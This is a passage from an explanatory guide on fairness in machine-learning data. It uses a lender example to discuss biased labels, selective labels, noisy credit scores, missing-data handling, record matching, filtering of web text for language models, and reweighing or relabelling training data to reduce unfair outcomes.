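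The model's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. The maker and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced one measure of bias in the scores by 84%. They planned to develop this into a later version of the product. The reduction is not evidence that more Black patients received care.

Researchers have since worked on ways to catch such faults earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a measure that compares how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed clearly between Black and White patients when the label was total cost, but not when the label was chronic conditions. A developer could therefore use the measure to compare labels in advance, although differences remained among lower-risk patients. *Falsifying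 Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model predicts the intended quantity, since a model can pass fairness tests while predicting the wrong one.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* is more pessimistic about existing methods. It argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost, which reliably measures how much care people use. That is probably true of a check on all patients together. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by using an ordinary calibration test, once they compared the groups on health instead of cost.

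### Past decisions and missing outcomes

The lender could train a model to predict repayment instead of its officers' decisions. But it knows who repaid only among the 5,600 people it approved. In this example all of them did, so the records show a 100% repayment rate in both groups and don't reveal any problem. They also contain no defaults for a model to learn from. A real loan book would include some defaults, but it would still lack everyone the officers refused.

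Because the refused applicants' outcomes are missing, the share of group B's creditworthy applicants that the officers approved could be anywhere from 40%, if all 1,200 refused applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. This uncertainty doesn't affect demographic parity, but it does affect equal opportunity and classification error, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives as an example of a measure of accuracy.

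*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation. As its title suggests, one response is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model's estimates. The lender would have to base those estimates on approved applicants, so they could be wrong for refused ones. If officers refused people because of something they noticed in an interview and did not record, refused applicants could differ from approved ones with identical records.

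Biased labels also affect the choice of features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem in the health-cost case. Suppose the lender's file names the officer who handled each application, and two officers made most of the wrongful refusals. Adding the officer's name as a feature would help a model predict the officers' decisions, so its test accuracy would rise, but it would also refuse more of the creditworthy people whom the officers wrongly refused.

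Some labels record real events, but ones that officials looked for unevenly. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of arrests, which are concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods that the police watch more closely. Medical records similarly omit illnesses that nobody diagnosed.

Even complete repayment records would not settle every question of fairness, because discrimination can affect repayment itself. Kusner and Loftus make this point in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If employers are less willing to hire disabled people, some disabled people will struggle to repay loans for that reason. A lender can record their defaults correctly and satisfy equal opportunity while passing on the employers' discrimination. Relabelling the defaults as repayments would not solve the problem,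 because lending more to people who are likely to default could hurt them too.

### Credit files that are less informative for some groups

A correct label is of limited use if the features predict it poorly. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the US credit records of 50 million people to study how well a common credit score predicted default among mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. The AUC was 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

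Noise can reduce approvals even if the lender is not prejudiced. A lender that knows a score is unreliable will give it less weight and rely more on the average for the applicant's group. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model,

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average,

where w is larger for more precise scores. Suppose the group average is 50, the lender requires an estimate of 60, and an applicant scores 70. With w = 0.8, the estimate is 66 and the applicant gets a loan. With w = 0.4, it is 58 and the lender refuses. Noise also pulls low scores up towards the average, so it reduces a group's approval rate only when the lender's requirement is above that average.

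Blattner and Nelson next asked whether a better model could solve the problem. They trained several kinds, some with 219 variables. Neither building a separate model for each group nor giving the smaller group's records more weight made much difference. Differences in the length and content of people's files mattered more, and by a rough calculation they explained 46% to 53% of the gaps in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for people who had held one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

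They then estimated that if scores were equally precise for everyone, approvals of minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap with other applicants. Approvals of low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, so the paper's headline figure of "approximately half" does not describe their approval rates. Both estimates rely on a model in which risks follow a bell curve and lenders compete perfectly.

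To separate noise from prejudice, Blattner and Nelson looked at borrowers who barely qualified. They estimated these borrowers' risk using periods before regulatory examinations, when banks lend more freely in poorer areas. About 6.9% of the minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the non-minority borrowers. If lenders had set a higher bar for minority applicants, the minority borrowers who barely qualified should have defaulted less often than the others.

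Later work makes the remedy less clear. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people, so unlike Blattner and Nelson, they did not have to infer race from names and addresses. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years. By calibration, the score favours Black borrowers. But among people who did not fall behind, Black people's scores were on average 71 points lower than White people's, so the score disadvantages Black borrowers by a standard close to equal opportunity.

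Bakker and colleagues suggest that missed payments in early adulthood may restrict people's access to credit and so leave them with thin files. If so, fuller files would also contain more negative information, and the researchers cite work finding that additional account information would widen the gap between Black and White credit scores. Blattner and Nelson's estimate is therefore best read as the loss caused by noise in the mortgage market, which collecting more data might not recover.

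Horwich (2026) writes in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* that the company behind the score used ZIP codes as a proxy for ethnicity and reported no statistical bias against protected groups. This is weak reassurance, because Bakker and colleagues found that such proxies make racial gaps in scores look smaller than they are.

### How to audit a label

The lender can check its own label in five steps.

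1. **Write down the intended quantity.** For example, the applicant would not fall 90 days behind within two years of getting the loan. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy" for patients' outcomes or needs. A lender that asks a similar question should require a written reason, since anyone can tick "yes".
2. **List the ways in which the record could depart from it.** Officers may have applied different standards, lending policy may have changed, and some applicants may have withdrawn before a decision. For each one, note which group it is likely to affect more.
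3. **Obtain an independent measure for a sample.** The most direct way is to lend to some people whom the officers would have refused. In an article from Stanford GSB, Blattner suggests that banks experiment with loans to people with relatively low scores, as some financial technology companies already do.
4. **Compare the errors by group.** Suppose the lender makes loans to 200 randomly chosen refused applicants from each group. In group B, 33 repay, which suggests that between about 136 and 260 of the 1,200 would have. The officers' true positive rate for the group was therefore between 75% and 86%. In group A nobody repays, so the rate was probably at least 99%.
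5. **Change the target or correct the labels.** The lender still does not know which of the other refused applicants would have repaid, but it can train on repayment and include the sample. Each sampled record from group B then counts six times, because it represents six refused applicants, and each one from group A counts 16 times.

The experiment would be expensive because about 367 of the 400 loans would go bad, which would also hurt the borrowers. Real officers make mistakes in both directions, so the losses would probably be lower. The lender could limit them further by offering small loans or by choosing more people who only just missed approval. If it chooses more of these people, it has to adjust the weights in the fifth step.

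A cheaper measure is how refused applicants handled other debts. Blattner and Nelson used car loans, credit cards and home-equity loans, and more than 90% of the mortgage applicants had at least one loan. They also checked that defaults on these debts predicted mortgage defaults well among approved applicants. But someone may keep up with a credit card and still be unable to afford a mortgage. And if other lenders had also wrongly refused people in group B, the lender would have fewer records for the people it wants to know about.

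### When annotators disagree

If the lender can't observe repayment, it can ask experienced staff to reassess a sample of applications without seeing names, addresses or the original decisions. In other fields, paid annotators supply all the labels, for instance by marking which online comments are abusive. There is little research on how to acquire new labels fairly. Of the 41 studies that Deck and colleagues reviewed, 13 deal with label quality but only one with acquiring new labels, and that one offers no working method.

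At least two people should judge each application independently, and the lender should compare their agreement by group. Some agreement happens by chance, so a common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each approve half the applications would agree 50% of the time by chance. Agreement of 80% in group A and 65% in group B therefore gives kappas of 0.6 and 0.3. Agreement may be lower in group B because the instructions don't fit its members' circumstances, such as income from several informal jobs, or because its files contain too little information for anyone to judge.

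Inconsistent labels can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose reviewers judge whether loan applicants are creditworthy, and they label everyone in group A correctly but mislabel a random 10% of group B. If half of group B would repay, one in ten of the group B applicants labeled creditworthy would not. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would therefore appear to have a true positive rate of 90% in group B and 100% in group A.

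A majority vote reduces this kind of error. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if all three distrust informal income, the vote repeats their shared mistake and makes it look like a consensus. A reviewer who understands informal work could be right and still be outvoted every time. The lender should therefore keep the individual judgements and have someone examine why reviewers disagree before combining their judgements into a single label. Reviewers should not see the model's score first, because they may simply agree with it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* warns that partly automated labelling is especially likely to reinforce bias.

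### When decisions become training data

Once the lender uses a model, the model's decisions become part of the training data for the next one. Refused applicants produce no repayment data, so retraining tends to correct mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals.

Suppose the lender retrains every year on its latest decisions. Each new model rejects 5% of the creditworthy applicants in group B whom its predecessor would have approved, and approves none whom its predecessor would have rejected. The share of creditworthy people in group B who get loans falls from 80% to 76% after one year and 62% after five. Yet when the lender tests each model against its predecessor's decisions, the true positive rate in group B is always 95%. If the rate in group A stays at 100%, the gap between the groups stays within a 5-point limit every year.

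The loop can extend beyond one lender. Blattner and Nelson suggest that people who cannot borrow do not build the credit history that would let them borrow later. They call this "credit score hysteresis" but did not measure how strong it is. Bakker and colleagues found that large differences in repayment already exist by age 25, mostly from credit cards, student loans and unpaid bills, so past refusals by lenders are unlikely to fully explain these differences.

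The lender can detect the decline by continuing to lend to a small random sample of people whom the model would refuse, and checking every new model's predictions against whether they repay. It should mark these loans in the file. Otherwise a later team might mistake them for ordinary approvals, see how many defaulted, and conclude that the model had approved too many people in group B.

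## Cleaning, joining and filtering data

Even if the label is sound, the lender's data team must handle blank fields and implausible values, join the application file to records from other sources, and convert everything to the same codes before training. Any of these steps can remove or alter a larger share of one group's records than of another's, even though they make the data more consistent and complete and so would count as improvements under a framework such as Khatri and Brown's.

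Earlier examples put all the blank incomes in group B. Suppose instead that income is missing for 5% of group A and 20% of group B, or 400 people in each. If the data team drops incomplete records, 7,600 people from group A and 1,600 from group B remain, and group B's share of the file falls from 20% to 17.4%.

The applicants who are dropped may also differ from those who remain. Suppose that, in both groups, officers approved only one in ten of the applicants who left their income blank. Without those applicants, the approval rates are 62.6% and 47.5%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 15. The file now looks fairer, although the officers made the same decisions. Applicants will also keep leaving the field blank, so the model will have to decide on people like the ones the team dropped.

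*FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) found similar differences in Adult, a dataset of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. About 7% of the records were incomplete. Of the people with complete records, 24% had high incomes, compared with 14% of those with incomplete ones. Country of birth was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people.

### Why values are missing

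The right way to handle missing values depends on why they are missing. Statisticians use a framework that Donald Rubin proposed in the 1970s. In the notation of *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025), R is 1 when a value is missing and 0 when it is present, X is all the data, including the unrecorded values, and X_obs is the recorded part.

| Mechanism | Condition | Example at the lender | Consequence |
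|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(R given X) = P(R) | A scanning fault wiped incomes from random forms | Dropping records wastes data but does not distort it |
| Missing at random | P(R given X) = P(R given X_obs) | Some branches often skipped the question, and the file names the branch | Estimates can work if they use the columns that explain the blanks |
| Missing not at random | P(R given X) ≠ P(R given X_obs) | People with low incomes preferred not to state them | The file alone cannot show how far off an estimate is |

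The term "missing at random" is misleading, because values can be missing far more often in one group than another and still fit the definition, as long as recorded information fully explains the difference.

The lender's unequal rates rule out the first mechanism, but telling the other two apart requires the missing incomes themselves. The lender could phone a random 100 of the 400 people in group B and ask their incomes. If the answers are close to what their jobs and districts would suggest, it is reasonable to estimate missing incomes from those columns, but not if they are much lower.

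The average, the most common estimate, can be inaccurate even in the easier case. Suppose the stated incomes average €3,000 a month in group A and €2,400 in group B. Most of them come from group A, so the overall average is €2,896. Filling the blanks with that figure gives 400 people in group B nearly €500 more than their group's average. This makes income a less accurate feature for group B than for group A, a problem similar to that of the thin credit files Blattner and Nelson studied.

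The team could fill each blank with the average for the applicant's own group, but then two people with identical forms would get different incomes because of their ethnicity. It could also add a marker for "income not stated" and let the model learn what a blank predicts. This avoids inventing an income, but the marker is also a proxy for ethnicity, because half the people with blank incomes belong to group B, compared with 17.4% of everyone else.

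Some missing values look like real answers. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of a job application form that selects "AL" (Alabama) by default. Some blanks have a definite meaning. In one US census dataset, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them, so filling in the most common occupation would wrongly record children as having jobs.

### Outliers and suspected label errors

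An outlier is a value far from the rest. One common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average. Another uses the quartiles, which are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. It flags any value that is below the lower quartile or above the upper one by more than 1.5 times the distance between them. If the lender's quartiles are €2,400 and €3,600, the limits are €600 and €5,400.

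Both rules flag unusual values, which may still be correct. Group A supplies most of the incomes, so it largely determines the limits. A seasonal worker in group B who reported an income of €500 may have earned exactly that in the month of the application. Suppose the quartile rule flags 3% of group A, mostly high earners, and 6% of group B, mostly seasonal workers. Replacing their incomes with the average would make hundreds of correct figures wrong. The team can safely reject a negative income or an age of 212, but it should check merely unusual values against the original form.

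Software can also look for labels that seem wrong. It typically trains a model on the labels, finds records where the model confidently predicts a different label, and changes the label to match. Suppose ten people in group B have nearly identical applications, and officers refused eight and approved two. The software may change the two approvals to refusals. If the officers were wrong to refuse the other eight, it has removed the only correct labels. Flagged labels are useful cases for the label audit to examine, but the lender should not change them automatically.

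### How often automatic cleaning changes fairness

The largest study of these routine repairs is *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2023 paper. It used five public datasets: two from the US census (48,844 and 378,817 people), two on credit (150,000 and 1,000) and one on heart disease (70,000). The study used the real errors already in the data and added no artificial ones.

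They filled blank numbers with the column's mean, median or most common value, and blank categories with the most common category or a constant marker. They looked for outliers with the two rules above and with an isolation forest, which flags records that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest. They replaced outlying numbers with the mean, median or most common value, and flipped training labels suspected to be wrong. For each combination of dataset, repair and model type, they trained and tested 100 models, 26,400 in all, and compared them with models trained without the repair. They counted a difference only if it remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

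Guha and colleagues first checked whether errors were more common in disadvantaged groups, and generally did not find sufficient evidence that they were. The exception was missing values, which were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons. In the 2023 version of the paper, 17 columns had unequal rates of missing values between groups, and in 14 of them the rate was higher in the disadvantaged group. Which group had more outliers depended on the dataset and the detector, and suspected label errors were usually more common in the advantaged group.

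This does not show that the records of both groups are equally good. Missing values are easy to see, but without a verified copy of the data, nobody could confirm which outliers and labels were wrong. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may be better at finding the errors that affect the majority.

The effects of cleaning depended heavily on the fairness measure and the definition of the groups. The table shows how often filling in missing values made fairness significantly worse or better. In the remaining comparisons, it made no significant difference. Predictive parity, the yes-or-no form of calibration, means that an approval is equally reliable in each group.

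| Measure | Groups defined by one characteristic: worse / better | Groups defined by two: worse / better |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 36.1% / 24.1% | 38.9% / 22.2% |
| Equal opportunity | 37.0% / 14.8% | 22.2% / 27.8% |
| Predictive parity | 22.2% / 30.6% | 5.6% / 51.9% |

For groups defined by one characteristic, such as women or non-white people, filling in missing values was more than twice as likely to harm equal opportunity as to improve it. For groups defined by two, such as Black women compared with white men, it was slightly more likely to improve it than to harm it. The two results cover different people, however, because the second excludes anyone disadvantaged on only one of the two characteristics, as well as the larger credit dataset, which records age but no second characteristic.

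The table compares filling in missing values with deleting incomplete records. Models generally cannot train on missing values, so the researchers deleted incomplete records from the training data for the unrepaired version. Deletion often did better on equal opportunity, but filling in missing values reduced accuracy in only 13% of cases.

Repairing outliers was the least useful step, and it reduced accuracy in nearly half the cases. For groups defined by one characteristic, it worsened equal opportunity in 48.7% of cases and improved it in 3.7%. The quartile rule did harm most often, probably because it flagged so many valid records as outliers.

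Flipping suspected label errors had the strongest effects. It improved accuracy in over 60% of cases and equal opportunity in 81% (100% when two characteristics defined the groups). But it worsened demographic parity in over 75% of cases and worsened predictive parity more often than it improved it. Models trained on the flipped labels approved more people and made more mistaken approvals in the advantaged group. The researchers never flipped labels in the test data, so they measured the gain in equal opportunity against the original labels, which may have been biased.

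A team that tests several cleaning methods can usually find one that does not worsen fairness. Guha and colleagues studied 60 combinations of dataset, characteristic, type of error and fairness measure. At least one method left fairness no worse in 53 of them, and at least one improved it in 30. Only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. When categorical values were missing, filling them with a constant marker improved fairness in 35 cases, while other methods improved it in 18.

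### Whether to delete or fill in

Later studies of deletion have had conflicting results. For *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) took complete versions of three common datasets and removed values under each of Rubin's mechanisms, at a missingness rate of 50%. They then compared deletion with filling the gaps using the most common value, a regression estimate, or the values of the most similar records (nearest neighbours). Deletion and the most common value very often gave the fairest models, and nearest neighbours often gave the least fair. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that a more precise estimate may reproduce the bias in the data more closely.

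Deletion often reduced accuracy as well, and some of that fairness arose because a model that has learned less has fewer ways to distinguish between groups. In the extreme, a model that approved everyone would satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity. More interestingly, Bhatti and colleagues also found many cases in which filling in the most common value improved fairness without reducing accuracy.

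Even those results depend on the test records. In a German credit dataset with older and younger applicants, filling blanks with the most common value often gave the fairest model when the test records also had filled-in values, and often the least fair when they were complete. The first test is more realistic for a lender, because future applicants will also leave blanks.

Arif Khan and colleagues advise strongly against deleting incomplete records. They ran 29,736 experiments with 15 methods of handling missing data on seven datasets, usually making 30% of the records incomplete. Deletion was the worst method for accuracy, particularly on small datasets. Its effect on fairness was less clear. On a bank marketing dataset it made the model fairer in some cases, because the blanks simulated disadvantaged people withholding details that would have hurt their chances.

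Most methods that filled in missing values before training left the gap in true positive rates about as large as with complete data, roughly 10 points on a census income dataset and 20 on the bank dataset. Filling in values well therefore doesn't remove unfairness that the model would have had with complete data. The study supports Guha and colleagues' conclusion that no method reliably preserves fairness, but it is not an independent replication, because two of its four authors also worked on that paper.

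Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022), in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, tested nine imputation methods and found none that was fairer for every type of model. They only tested data with values deleted completely at random, the least likely pattern of missing data in practice. Schelter and colleagues found that including records with filled-in values in the Adult dataset made no significant difference to the ratio of the two groups' selection rates.

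Sophisticated methods for filling in missing values are not a safe default either. Arif Khan and colleagues found that neither the accuracy of the filled-in values nor how equal that accuracy was across groups reliably predicted the final model's accuracy or fairness. On their largest dataset, with about 242,000 training records, filling in medians took about a second, while the slowest method took 29 hours. The lender could sensibly start by keeping all 10,000 records, trying a simple method with and without a marker for blanks, and comparing the results with those from deletion.

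The lender will need to repeat the comparison after release. When the rate or cause of missing values changed between training and testing, the gap in true positive rates on a diabetes dataset also changed, with no consistent pattern. The lender is about to introduce such a change with its new online form. If the form makes income compulsory, blanks will disappear, but some applicants may enter a guess or a zero. The team that monitors the model should track blanks, zeros and suspiciously round figures for each group.

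Cleaning steps can also interact, and testing each step separately would miss this. Some teams score each training record by how much it improves the model and discard the lowest-scoring records. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) reports that the effect of such pruning on the mix of groups depends on how the team filled in missing values beforehand.

### Matching records and translating codes

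The lender also wants each applicant's credit history, so it joins its file to a credit bureau's by full name and date of birth. This fails for people who changed their surname on marriage, whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, or who have two family names that clerks enter in different orders. Suppose the match fails for 2% of group A and 12% of group B. If the lender has already dropped records without an income and now keeps only those that match, it is left with 7,448 people from group A and 1,408 from group B. Group B now makes up 15.9% of the remaining applicants.

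A false match is worse for the applicant than a missed one, because a stranger's debts may appear on the application. Suppose the bureau has records on 800,000 people in group A and 200,000 in group B, with birth dates spread over 15,000 days. Two random people in group A have the same full name with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In group B, where a few surnames are very common, the probability is 1 in 500. The expected number of strangers who match an applicant is then

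group A: 800,000/(10,000 × 15,000) = 0.005

group B: 200,000/(500 × 15,000) = 0.027

About one in 190 applicants from group A would match a stranger, compared with about one in 37 from group B. Software that removes duplicates can also mistake two people for one and merge their records. Requiring the same address would prevent most false matches but would miss people who have moved recently, including many tenants. The lender should check a sample of matches by hand and report missed and false matches for each group. It can keep unmatched applicants in the file, mark them as unmatched, and search for their histories under previous names.

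Codes cause problems when sources classify people differently. Suppose the lender's file distinguishes self-employed people from unemployed people, while a file it bought codes both as "other". The easiest way to make the files consistent is to use "other" throughout. Suppose also that 60% of 1,000 self-employed applicants would repay, as would 20% of 600 unemployed applicants. Across both categories, 45% would repay. A model that uses only this feature and approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying would accept the self-employed applicants before the change and refuse them after it. If 600 of the self-employed applicants belong to group B and 400 to group A, 30% of group B would lose loans they would otherwise have received, compared with 5% of group A.

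Merging ethnicity codes from two sources can hide differences in approval rates between communities, because the shared code shows only their average rate. A lender should keep the original code next to the shared one and record how it translated each value. Where a detailed code has no counterpart in the other source, "unknown" is safer than a guess.

Old codes can be impossible to interpret without such notes. According to the documentation for the German credit dataset in these studies, more than 96% of the people in it are foreign workers. Guha and colleagues consider this a likely error and left out the foreign-worker column, which other versions of the dataset treat differently. The dataset also combines sex and marital status in one code, so they had to extract sex before comparing men with women.

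### What filters remove from web text

Language models learn from billions of web pages, and developers discard most of what they collect. A blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word, usually an obscene one. Other filters use a model to score how likely a page is to be in the desired language, how offensive it is, or how closely it resembles "high-quality" text such as Wikipedia. They discard pages that score badly.

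Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that the blocklist for C4, a widely used collection of web text, disproportionately removed African American English and pages that mention sexual orientation. In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues found that a quality filter like the one used for GPT-3 gave higher scores to student newspapers from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. A filter can therefore favour some people's writing even without a blocklist.

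*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 collections of mostly English text for what it calls African American Language. A classifier identified 447,032 such documents in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. The blocklist removed 37% of these documents, but about 8% of all documents. In the other collections, the share of African American Language ranged from 0.18% in one with little filtering to 0.0009% in one restricted to educational pages.

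They also ran 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on texts in African American Language and in the English typical of white Americans. Thirteen gave the African American Language texts lower average scores. How many texts the filters would remove depends on where the developer sets the threshold, but small differences add up when a developer uses several filters in a row. If each of five independent filters keeps 95% of the texts in one dialect and 85% in another, the five together keep 77% of the first and 44% of the second.

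The classifier makes these figures uncertain. Native speakers read a sample of the documents it had found in C4, and saw features of the dialect in only 23% of those it had identified with more than 90% confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of musicians. Some of the 37% may therefore be spam whose removal does no harm. The readers also noticed a text in Hawaiian Creole, so the classifier can confuse the dialect with others.

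Turning the filters off would not give a good picture of how people speak. The blocklist removed many abusive texts. Among the documents with features of the dialect that remained in C4, the readers thought about half were unlikely to be by native speakers, and some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents the classifier found overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Transcripts of ordinary conversation scored better than lyrics or social media posts on most filters, but few are online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

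A developer can measure what each filter removes by dialect, language and topic, and have speakers of the affected dialects and languages read a sample of the discarded pages. The lender cannot do this if it buys a language model to summarise applicants' letters, because it never sees the training data. It can still write the same letter in several dialects and check whether the summaries differ.

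### Approving cleaning rules

The table below shows how the file changes if the lender's data team drops records with blank incomes, then unmatched records, then outliers. It assumes that being unmatched and being an outlier are unrelated to approval and to each other.

| After this step | Group A | Group B | Group B's share | Approval rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw file | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20.0% | 60.0% / 40.0% |
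| Drop blank incomes | 7,600 | 1,600 | 17.4% | 62.6% / 47.5% |
| Drop unmatched records | 7,448 | 1,408 | 15.9% | 62.6% / 47.5% |
| Drop income outliers | 7,225 | 1,324 | 15.5% | 62.6% / 47.5% |

The lender has lost a third of group B's records and a tenth of group A's. An accurate report that 85% of all records passed the quality checks would hide this difference. Other warning signs are a cleaning script with no owner, a rule whose reason nobody remembers, and an overwritten raw file.

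The following procedure would catch the problem.

1. **Keep the raw file and set aside the test applicants first.** The team works on a copy. It calculates averages and outlier limits from the training records alone, then applies them to the test records, because otherwise information from the test leaks into the model. It does not drop test applicants with blanks, since real ones will need decisions.
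2. **Count the groups before and after every step.** The count covers changed values as well as deleted records. If only a random sample of 2,300 applicants has stated their ethnicity, the lender can still measure the 15-point difference in blank incomes with a margin of about 4 points.
3. **Train the model with and without each step.** The team compares fairness on the same test applicants, repeats the training several times, and finally tests all the steps together.
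4. **Report results separately for incomplete records.** High accuracy on them can be deceptive. In Adult, models were more accurate for people with missing values, probably because more of them had low incomes and were easy to classify.
5. **Choose the method on one set of records and report its results on another.** If the team tries ten methods and reports the best score on the data it used to choose, some of the apparent improvement will be luck.

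Software can do much of this. Schelter and colleagues' tool, FairPrep, prevents users from accessing the test data, fits every repair on the training data, and calculates 25 measures for each group. They built it partly because an existing framework for comparing fairness methods had used test data to choose model settings and had always removed records with missing values. Another open-source tool, mlinspect, tracks records through a Python data pipeline and warns if an operation sharply changes a group's share of the records.

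The owner of the application file, who already approves each use of it, decides whether a loss is acceptable, since neither tool can determine that. The owner could require approval for any step that removes or changes records if the share affected differs between groups by more than 2 percentage points. All three steps in the table would need approval. For each step, the data team would submit the rule, the reason for it, the counts by group, the effect on the chosen fairness measure and the alternatives it tried. The owner might then reject the first step, allow the second only if unmatched applicants stay in the file with a marker, and limit the third to impossible values.

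The lender can keep the raw applications only for its normal retention period, and Article 4a limits how long it can hold data on ethnicity. It should therefore make these comparisons while it still has the data. If the team changes a cleaning rule later, the lender will need a fresh sample of applicants before the owner can approve the change.

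## Changing the training data to reduce unfair outcomes

Even if the lender keeps all 10,000 records through cleaning, its file still links approval to ethnicity, because officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The data team can weaken that link before training by giving records different weights (reweighing), copying some and dropping others (resampling), changing labels (relabelling), adjusting features (feature repair) or adding artificial records. Kamiran and Calders (2012) describe the first three methods in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* and call relabelling "massaging".

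### How reweighing works

If ethnicity and approval were unrelated, approved applicants from group B would make up 0.2 × 0.56 = 11.2% of the file. They actually make up 8%, so each of their records should count 11.2/8 = 1.4 times. The general formula is

weight = P(group) × P(label)/P(group and label).

| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
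| Group A, approved | 4,800 | 44.8% | 48% | 0.93 | 4,480 |
| Group A, refused | 3,200 | 35.2% | 32% | 1.10 | 3,520 |
| Group B, approved | 800 | 11.2% | 8% | 1.40 | 1,120 |
| Group B, refused | 1,200 | 8.8% | 12% | 0.73 | 880 |

The weighted approval rate is 4,480/8,000 = 56% in group A and 1,120/2,000 = 56% in group B. This always works, because multiplying a cell's actual share by its weight gives P(group) × P(label), and dividing that by P(group) leaves P(label), which is the same for everyone. The size of each group and the overall approval rate do not change. The training program then minimises

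(1/10,000) × Σ wᵢ × loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

so a disagreement with an officer who approved someone in group B costs the model almost twice as much as a disagreement with one who refused someone in group B.

Without the weights, the crude model that used only an applicant's district approved 90% of group A and 20% of group B. In the weighted training data, the approval rate is 56% in both districts, so the model now scores everyone 0.56 and approves all 10,000 applicants. This removes the 70-point gap, but 4,200 of those applicants would not repay.

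With more features, the model could distinguish between applicants again, and making the groups' weighted approval rates equal would not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose 60% of group A score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2, while everyone in group B scores 0.56. Both groups average 0.56, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model approves 60% of group A and all of group B.

Reweighing also requires the ethnicity of everyone in the training data, whereas a sample of 2,300 applicants was enough to measure the approval gap. If the lender used district as a proxy for ethnicity, the weighted approval rates would be 58.3% and 46.7%, which leaves more than half of the original gap. When a group is very small, reweighing can also give a few records too much influence. If officers had approved only three of 100 applicants from one community, each of those three records would count almost 19 times, and whatever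 those three people happened to have in common would strongly affect the model.

### What equal approval rates do to the lender's applicants

Of the lender's applicants, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. Reweighing sets the weighted approval rate for both groups to 56%, which is 4 points below group A's repayment rate and 6 points above group B's. A model that reproduced the weighted rates would refuse at least 320 people in group A who would repay and approve at least 120 in group B who would default.

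The lender could instead aim for the true repayment rates. If its label audit had shown that half of group B would repay, it could weight that group's approvals by 1.25 and its refusals by 0.83, and leave group A's weights unchanged. This gives the right rate, but it does not identify the 200 people the officers wrongly refused. Their records are still labelled "refused" but count for less.

Suppose group B contains two kinds of applicant that do not occur in group A: people with several informal jobs and people with seasonal work. Officers approved 160 and refused 200 of each kind. The refused informal workers would all have repaid, and the refused seasonal workers would all have defaulted. A model trained on the original file scores both kinds 0.44 and refuses them. With the standard weights, it scores both 0.60 and approves them, which corrects the 200 mistaken refusals of informal workers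 but also approves the 200 seasonal workers who would default. Evidence about repayment would be needed to tell which kind to approve.

### Resampling, relabelling and feature repair

Resampling produces the same balance as reweighing by copying and dropping whole records, which helps if the training software does not accept weights. The lender would copy 320 approved applicants from group B and 320 refused ones from group A, then drop 320 refused applicants from group B and 320 approved ones from group A. Uniform resampling picks these records at random. Preferential resampling, as *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) describes it, picks records near the decision boundary, where the model's predictions are least certain. The lender has to set aside its test applicants before copying any records. Otherwise, with a random 20% test set, about a third of the copies would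 end up on the opposite side of the split from their originals, and the model would be tested on people who were also in its training data.

Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes. The team trains a model to rank applicants, marks the highest-ranked refusals in group B as approvals, and marks the lowest-ranked approvals in group A as refusals. To equalise the rates, it has to change

0.20 × 8,000 × 2,000/10,000 = 320

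labels in each group. The officers' labels were wrong about repayment in 200 cases. Even if the ranking found every one of those 200, the new labels would be wrong in 440: 120 people in group B who would default and 320 in group A who would repay. Changing labels to match evidence from an audit is a different matter, because the evidence determines how many labels change and which ones.

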